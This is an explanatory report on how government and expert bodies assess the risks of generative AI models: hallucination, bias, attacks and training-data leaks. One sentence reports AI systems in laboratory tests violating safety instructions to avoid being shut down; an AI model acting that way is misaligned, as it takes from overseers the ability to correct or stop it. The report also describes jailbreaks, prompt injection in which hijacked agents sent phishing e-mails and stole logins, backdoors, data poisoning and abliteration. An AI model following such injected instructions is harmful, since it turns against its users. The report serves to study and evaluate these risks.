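# Risks of generative AI models: what government and expert reviews find on reliability, bias, attacks and training data

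## What are generative AI models, and who assesses their risks?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to an input. The best known are language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

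These models sometimes produce false statements, work less well for some groups than others, fail under attack, or reveal material from their training data. Auditors, standards institutes, regulators and scientific panels have reviewed these risks. Most of these risks begin while the model is being built.

### How developers make a language model

The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the one that uses it in a product or service is its deployer. If a hospital builds a patient helpline on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

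The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers begin by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. GAO found in 2024 that developers also license data from third parties and collect data from their own users, including prompts, account details and location, though some let users opt out. Three of the four risks arise at this stage. Anyone who can alter a public web page may be able to alter what a model learns. Private or copyrighted text that the filters miss becomes training data. A model also reproduces the biases and gaps in its sources, so languages with little text online are at a disadvantage from the start.

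Next comes pre-training, the first stage of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make that token a little more probable. In symbols, it minimises

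$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and treat "Canberra" as one token. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of about 0.5 at that point. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is about 3, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

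The formula does not measure whether text is true. If a web page wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, training on that page makes "Sydney" a more probable answer. Models mostly learn the right answer because right answers outnumber wrong ones in the training text, but this is less reliable for rare facts. The result, according to the United Nations panel, is that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. The formula also explains how training data can leak, because a model can lower its loss on a passage that occurs many times by storing it nearly word for word.

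Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, including whether it answers questions helpfully. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward some outputs over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. A second AI system can replace the human judges, working from a short list of principles. For mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer is correct. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from post-training. This stage also adds a second source of bias, because somebody has to decide which answers count as good. GAO's *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (2024) notes that feedback methods can steer a model in malicious directions as easily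 as in beneficial ones.

A deployed model is part of a system that also includes a user interface, filters and often a connection to outside information. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, which tends to make answers more accurate. An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and to act through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an e-mail account. It could, for example, book a flight as well as suggest one.

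Each addition brings its own risks. The model receives the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens, and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) similarly notes that these systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious instructions. Agents also make ordinary mistakes more dangerous because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, people have less chance to step in before the harm occurs.

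Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and anyone can download and run the trained parameters. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on the developer's servers.

### Terms for the four risks

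| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends | A tool that summarises medicine leaflets gets every dose right |
| Hallucination | False content stated as if it were fact; some US government documents use "confabulation" | A legal brief cites a case that never existed |
| Bias | A systematic difference in how a model treats or serves groups, languages or viewpoints; bodies disagree about which differences count | The same CV gets a lower rating under a different name |
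| Safeguard | Any measure meant to prevent harmful outputs, misuse or leaks | A filter blocks instructions for making a weapon |
| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block | A user asks the model to play a character without rules |
| Prompt injection | Instructions placed in content that a model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes | Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward the user's e-mails |
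| Data poisoning | Changing or adding training data in order to change how the trained model behaves | An attacker buys an expired web domain that a dataset still lists, and replaces its pages |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input | A coding model writes insecure code only after one odd phrase |
| Memorisation | The storing of training data in a model in a form from which someone can reproduce it | The first line of an e-mail signature brings out a stranger's phone number |
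| Membership inference | Working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | A researcher concludes that a model trained on a particular patient's file |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models | GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems |
| Red teaming | Testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail | Hired experts spend a week trying to extract dangerous advice |

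Documents differ in how they use terms, most confusingly "prompt injection". GAO applies it to text that users type themselves, and treats a jailbreak as one kind of prompt injection. The table uses "jailbreak" for a user working against the developer's rules and "prompt injection" for a third party working against the user.

### The reviewing bodies

The bodies that assess generative AI models seldom have both access to the models and power over their developers. The US and UK testing institutes can examine some models before release, but only with the developers' consent. European data protection authorities can impose fines, but they deal with personal data rather than the safety of a model's answers.

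| Body | Mandate | Main output | Access to models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (United States) | Audit and analysis for Congress | Technology assessments and audits | Developers' documents and interviews; in 2026 also tests of public chatbots | None over developers; recommendations to federal agencies |
| NIST, including CAISI (United States) | Measurement and standards; CAISI concentrates on national security | Guidelines; evaluations of US and foreign models | Voluntary agreements with developers; open-weight models by download | None |
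| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing on advanced AI for the UK government | Evaluation reports; secretariat of the International AI Safety Report | Voluntary agreements, often before release | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Shared scientific assessment, begun after the 2023 Bletchley summit | Reports in 2025 and 2026 | None of its own; a synthesis of existing research | None; no policy recommendations |
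| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific assessment for member states under a 2025 General Assembly resolution | Preliminary report in July 2026; full report due in 2027 | None of its own; an assessment of existing evidence | None |
| European data protection authorities | Enforcement of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Decisions on companies; joint opinions | Power to demand information in an investigation | Binding orders and fines |
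| National cybersecurity agencies, such as the UK's NCSC and Germany's BSI | Protection of networks; security advice | Guidance on building and running AI systems securely | Not central to the guidance | Mostly advisory |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation | Governance frameworks and testing tools | A framework for generative AI; test toolkits | Companies that volunteer | None for the framework |
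| China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 | Technical standards, which the internet regulator uses | Security requirements for training data and model answers | Regulator's review before public launch | Standards formally voluntary; the regulator's rules bind providers |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Commerce Department. Its US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre has since changed names again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* calls it CAISSI and uses "SI" where it used to use "AI". Most of the centre's published evaluations carry the older name.

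In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The agreements cover testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the mandate NIST sets out, the centre evaluates dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it must also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards. An assessor that also promotes American technology can still measure risks well, but readers have reason to want its measurements made public.

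That has become harder. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026, carried by PBS News). The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. NIST still lists a draft guide from the centre on measuring how far AI increases what people can do, open for public comment until February 2027. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but has not made it public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

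GAO reports to Congress rather than to the president, and it has followed generative AI for longer than most. It presents its first four reports as one body of work, and five later publications return to parts of the subject:

- June 2024, *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications*: GAO explained how the models work and what eight leading companies offered.
- October 2024, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations*: GAO described all four risks and the developers' countermeasures, without testing whether those work.
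- April 2025, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*: GAO examined energy, water and five risks to people, and found that missing company data prevented firm conclusions.
- July 2025, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*: GAO traced the ninefold growth in federal uses and the obstacles that officials met.
- December 2025, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*: GAO summarised common attacks and concluded that no current system is immune.
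- March 2026, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*: GAO found that the White House budget office had not fully addressed eight of ten privacy challenges.
- April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*: GAO studied how agencies buy AI of every kind.
- October 2026, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*: GAO bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots with common techniques.
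- November 2026, *AI and Cybersecurity*: GAO assessed what AI adds to cyberattacks and to defence.

### Who covers bias, privacy and copyright now?

The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition does not. A footnote acknowledges the narrower scope, but the reasons given for it don't imply that the omitted risks have shrunk. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expect careful analysis to be most useful there because uncertainty is greatest. They also wanted to complement other assessments, such as the UN panel's, that cover broader concerns like fairness and privacy.

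This division of labour is sensible, but the other half of the work is not finished. According to the United Nations (2026), the UN panel has 40 members and seven domains, one of which is human rights, information and democracy, and its first comprehensive report will come in 2027. Its preliminary report covers the uneven spread of AI across languages and regions, but has no separate chapter on data protection or copyright. The two projects also share people. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. This overlap should help the projects avoid duplication, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

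Reliability and attacks remain well covered. The 2026 International AI Safety Report and GAO's work cover both, and the testing institutes and cybersecurity agencies provide more material on attacks. NIST is also building shared tests. Its new AI Technology Evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

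Fewer reviewers assess bias. Bias and data privacy are two of the five human risks in GAO's April 2025 assessment, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025). The focus areas listed for CAISI in a presentation by NIST (2026) concern adoption, security and competition with China, and do not include bias. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues cover one part of the subject, weaker performance in languages other than English, but they list it as a limit on capability.

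The European authorities are the reviewers that can enforce rules on personal data, while GAO's March 2026 audit covers only the US government's own use of AI. No body in the table is responsible for copyright. In 2024, GAO described the law on training with protected works as unclear but did not pursue the question. Since then, mainly the courts and specialist offices such as the US Copyright Office have dealt with it.

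## How do the reviewers gather their evidence?

For its October 2024 assessment, GAO relied mostly on what developers told it about their models. The International AI Safety Report draws on published research. NIST consulted the public when it drew up a catalogue of generative AI risks, and CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, ran its own tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The conclusions a finding can support depend a good deal on which of these methods produced it.

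### Documents and interviews: GAO's 2024 assessment

GAO worked on the assessment from June to October 2024, at the request of Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, and drew on related work it had started in 2023. It chose eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. The sample is reasonable for a study of what leading companies do, but it favours companies that had already made such commitments and includes no Chinese developer.

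GAO's staff interviewed company representatives and read white papers, guidance documents and model cards, in which developers describe a model's training, intended uses and test results. For attacks, they also relied on a NIST taxonomy. Outside experts then commented on a draft.

From the developers' literature and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, GAO identified five common practices:

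- **Benchmark tests.** GAO lists five examples: MMLU for general reasoning, MATH and GSM8K for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level questions and HumanEval for programming. All five measure ability. None measures bias, resistance to attack or leakage of training data.
- **Multidisciplinary teams.** Engineers, subject experts and lawyers examine a model before release, and the developer may delay the release because of what they find.
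- **Red teaming.** Developers hire people to look for weaknesses, including in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **Monitoring after release.** Developers look for misuse. One told GAO that it restricts users who break its policies.
- **Privacy and safety policies.** These guide work inside the company. One developer's policy on choosing training data emphasises diversity of gender, race and ethnicity.

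GAO says it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices" and that nobody may fully know how well they work. Much of the assessment's scepticism comes from the experts. One said that a developer may not use multidisciplinary teams on all of its models. Others said that red teaming sometimes misses a vulnerability, or finds one that is not then successfully fixed.

This method works well for finding out what companies say they do. Reviewers can also use it to find admissions, in the developers' own documents, that their models may give false answers, show bias or fail when attacked. Those admissions are better evidence than the descriptions of precautions, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product.

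The weakness is that the company decides what to disclose. One developer published a paper in which an older version of its model followed a certain prompt injection and the newer version identified it as prohibited. This shows progress on a prompt that the developer picked, but it doesn't show what share of attacks still succeed, and GAO had no data of its own to calculate it. GAO did test chatbots directly in covert work published two years later.

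### Expert synthesis: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a writing team of more than 30 people. Bengio and colleagues say that outside specialists first review early drafts of its parts. The team then sends a combined draft to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers incorporate the comments they judge appropriate.

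The nominees on the panel give only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Both rules help keep governments from bargaining over the text. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. They know the technology unusually well, but have an interest in how the report describes their models.

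Over 100 experts contributed to the report and had a chance to object to its findings, but they may not all endorse every finding. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser.

The UN panel's members write its report themselves. They serve in a personal capacity, not as government delegates. According to the United Nations, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as agreement, and to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

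Because the UN report needs its members' consensus, its claims have wider formal backing than those in the International AI Safety Report, where the writers have the final say. But a consensus rule probably favours cautious wording, and readers can't tell which members doubted which claims. The Safety Report can more freely include findings that some reviewers dislike, so its quality depends more on its writers' judgement.

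A synthesis is most useful for separating questions that a single study tends to treat as one, such as whether a harm occurs and how common or severe it is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity is scarce.

But a synthesis can't answer questions that the research leaves open. Where only developers hold the data, reviewers have to repeat the developers' figures or give none. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, well below the UN panel's figure five months later. A user count is easy to update, but by the time a panel has reviewed a study of a safeguard, few people may still use the models studied.

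### Public consultation: NIST's Generative AI Profile

Biden's executive order also required NIST to write a guide to the risks of generative AI. The guide is a "profile", which applies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, to a particular technology or setting. An open working group contributed through an online workspace. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024, accepted comments until 2 June and released the final version on 26 July.

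The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
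| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or treating it as human |
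| Information integrity | Cheaper production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults, among others |
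| Value chain and component integration | Outside data or components that nobody can properly trace or vet |

NIST restricted the list to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST did not state this rule in the April draft, which included misspecified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its definition of "human-AI configuration". NIST removed both from the definition in July.

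Two years later the United Nations panel reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The rule keeps guesswork out of a catalogue, but it also keeps out a new risk until somebody has demonstrated it, and by then the models may already be in wide use.

NIST did not apply the rule very strictly either. Weapons information is first on the list, although the profile cites research in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine does. NIST seems to have included it because the potential harm is so large, which is a defensible reason but not the one NIST gives.

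Consultation improved some of the definitions. The final version includes a note that a difference between groups is hard to call a harm because people disagree about what to compare it with. NIST therefore chose examples in which a person ends up worse off than if there had been no AI system.

The suggested actions follow the risks and are grouped under the framework's four headings of govern, map, measure and manage. They fill 35 pages, down from 52 in the draft. Most concern the four topics the working group discussed: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracking where a piece of content came from). The advice, all of it voluntary, is therefore narrower than the list of risks.

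A catalogue like this gives organisations a checklist and a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show which risk to tackle first. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but it doesn't rank the twelve risks by either. It attributes the difficulty of estimating risk partly to a lack of visibility into training data and to the "generally immature state of the science" of measuring AI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that NIST released Dioptra, a platform for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance, on the same day as the profile.

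The profile has since lost much of its political support. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. Those subjects overlap with information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, which are three of the profile's twelve risks. NIST still hosts the July 2024 text, and organisations can use it.

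### Hands-on testing: CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The same Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, so developers could not have trained on those.

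One group of tests concerned agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against an agent. In earlier work, CAISI had used AgentDojo, a testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's e-mails, and the tools to do it. One of the e-mails contains an attacker's instructions. The tester checks whether the agent finished the user's task or did what the attacker wanted.

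In the release on the results, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre reported three findings on security and bias:

- **Hijacked agents.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and stole login details.
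- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
- **State narratives.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The jailbreak result is the easiest to interpret because the release gives both percentages. "Twelve times more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to about 12%, or from 8% to nearly all attempts, and a company deciding whether to deploy an agent would want to know which. The gap on state narratives is large as a ratio, but the rates are modest. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2–3% for the American models.

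#### Objections to the design

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. In the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it proof that "American AI dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. A benchmark of Chinese Communist Party narratives can't show whether American models favour their own government's views, so it supports a finding about Chinese state influence but not a general ranking of models by political bias.

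A more technical objection is that CAISI tests American and Chinese models under different conditions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains CAISI's fullest account of its set-up. CAISI reached the American models through commercial cloud services, and for the security tests it left on the extra filters that their developers add for the public. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security.

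This comparison is realistic for a business choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and a paid American service. It is a poor test of whose training produces the more resistant model, because some of the American models' resistance may come from the filters. The 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, an American model with downloadable weights and so a better match for DeepSeek. But NIST's release reports the American models' results together, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did.

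CAISI has since explained that a fixed set of well-known attacks is a weak test of more robust models, because a developer can train a model against those attacks and still leave it vulnerable to new ones.

CAISI's finding that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's has also reversed since 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported CAISI's finding that GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results at 35% lower cost. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. The change shows that these results apply to particular versions. It is also mildly reassuring that CAISI published the later result, since the Commerce Secretary would presumably have preferred the opposite.

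#### What the later evaluations added

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covered ability and cost rather than security, but it shows what testing adds to a developer's own account. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was roughly level with American models about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine benchmarks used tasks that were not public.

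To combine benchmarks of different difficulty, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta_i$ and each task as a question with a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

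The gap in months still depends on which tasks are used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found V4 Pro comparable to a model released only five months earlier. CAISI averaged over five fields, so the two estimates are compatible, but either one alone could seem more precise than it is.

In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that the model's agreement with state narratives depended heavily on the language of the question. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September 2025 and warns against comparing these scores with the ones from that month.

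CAISI's July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 gave the most detailed security results. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in e-mails, calendar events or documents. It tried 31 public attacks, selected the most effective for each model and situation, and measured their success on fresh examples. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

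GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without openly malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Because it is an open-weight model, users can also remove its refusals altogether, for instance with a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

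Z.ai had published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards, so a reviewer who relied only on the developer's documents would have had nothing to report on either topic.

Limited access to a model can also restrict testing. The two governments' centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only a selection of cybersecurity tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker, so this success does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

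The greatest limit on all such testing is that evaluators see only the behaviour their tests bring out. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a November 2026 investigation of Chinese models that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A backdoor, for example, will not show up in a test unless the input happens to contain its trigger. According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but the GLM-5.2 assessment contains no test for them.

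### One claim, four methods

Each method would provide evidence about a different part of even a simple-sounding claim, such as that developers filter personal data before training.

GAO asked developers about their training data in 2024 and learned that they can filter and curate it before training, for example to reduce the use of sites that collect personal information. An expert added that e-mail addresses are fairly easy to find and remove, while identification numbers are harder. The developers did not share the details of their filtering, so GAO could not judge how well it worked. If a dataset contains ten million phone numbers and a filter removes 99% of them, 100,000 remain, even though the developer can truthfully say that it filters personal data.

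A panel of experts could collect published studies of personal data in training sets and model outputs. If studies of many models all found leaks, the panel could conclude that filters commonly miss personal data. It could say much less about a particular company's filter if nobody outside the company had studied it.

NIST's profile names and defines the problem, so a deployer knows to ask a supplier about it, but it does not record which suppliers filter their data. In the April 2024 draft, NIST said that consumers generally cannot know what personal information went into a model unless the training data is open to inspection.

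Testing could produce the most decisive evidence, but mainly of the filter's failures. The same draft cites attacks in which researchers extracted phone numbers from language models, along with identifiers that appeared in only one training document. One successful attack proves that the filter missed something, but a failed attack proves much less, because post-training may have taught the model to refuse while the data remains stored in its parameters.

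To check the filter itself, an outsider would need to count the personal details in random samples of the data from before and after filtering. The developers that GAO reviewed say their training data is proprietary.

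## How often do models get things wrong, and why?

Outsiders can study false answers more easily than training data, because anyone with access to a model can ask it a question and check the reply. But no single figure describes how often models fail. A model that always gives Einstein's birthday correctly may produce a false one for a local councillor, and an agent can do damage without outputting any false statements.

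Bengio and colleagues sort failures into the five classes in the table. All the cases come from their report except the letter-counting one, which comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

| Class | What goes wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model states false content as fact | An airline's chatbot cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist |
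| Basic reasoning failure | The model gets a simple inference or calculation wrong | In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | The input differs from the training data | A system mislabelled images when the lighting or setting changed |
| Tool-use failure | An agent uses a tool wrongly | An agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool |
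| Failure among several agents | Agents conflict or fail to coordinate | Agents mismanaged a shared resource because their own incentives conflicted with the group's welfare |

The classes overlap. Kalai and colleagues also classify a wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the user's own prompt. The error comes from the model receiving the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of separate letters, not from missing knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and finds the single D. More reasoning doesn't help in the same way with a fact that the model never learned.

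### Why models invent facts

Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI. The four asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors has two parts, one about pre-training and one about what comes after.

The first part starts from an ideal case in which every sentence of the training text is true. A model can learn spelling from such text because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model can only learn them one by one. Now suppose someone hands the model a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and uses the probability that the model assigns to each one to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

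$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it puts on the wrong side. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could plausibly produce. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because every correct date has 364 wrong ones. If the model missorts 10% of the pile, the share of its statements that are false is at least about 20% minus the two corrections.

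The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict the training text poorly, since people who write about birthdays usually give the date.

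For facts without a pattern, the theory also predicts roughly how many errors to expect. It uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a naturalist's net belong to species that she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly is of a species new to her is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many questions will concern facts that the data doesn't contain at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts that appear once, the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

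$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{|E_{\min}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_{\min}|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The corrections matter more than the rule of thumb suggests. For a perfectly calibrated model and $s = 20\%$, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8% with a million examples, and 18% with a hundred million.

Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, and they have trouble with questions that resemble a familiar one but differ in a detail, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead.

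### Why post-training doesn't remove the guesses

The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing, even though post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains, and usually better.

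A penalty changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 3 = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is above 75%. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

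Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions on a 100-question test. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If only correct answers count, the model that guesses scores 70 and the model that abstains scores 60. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the 30 wrong guesses lower the first score to 70 − 90, or −20, while the second stays at 60.

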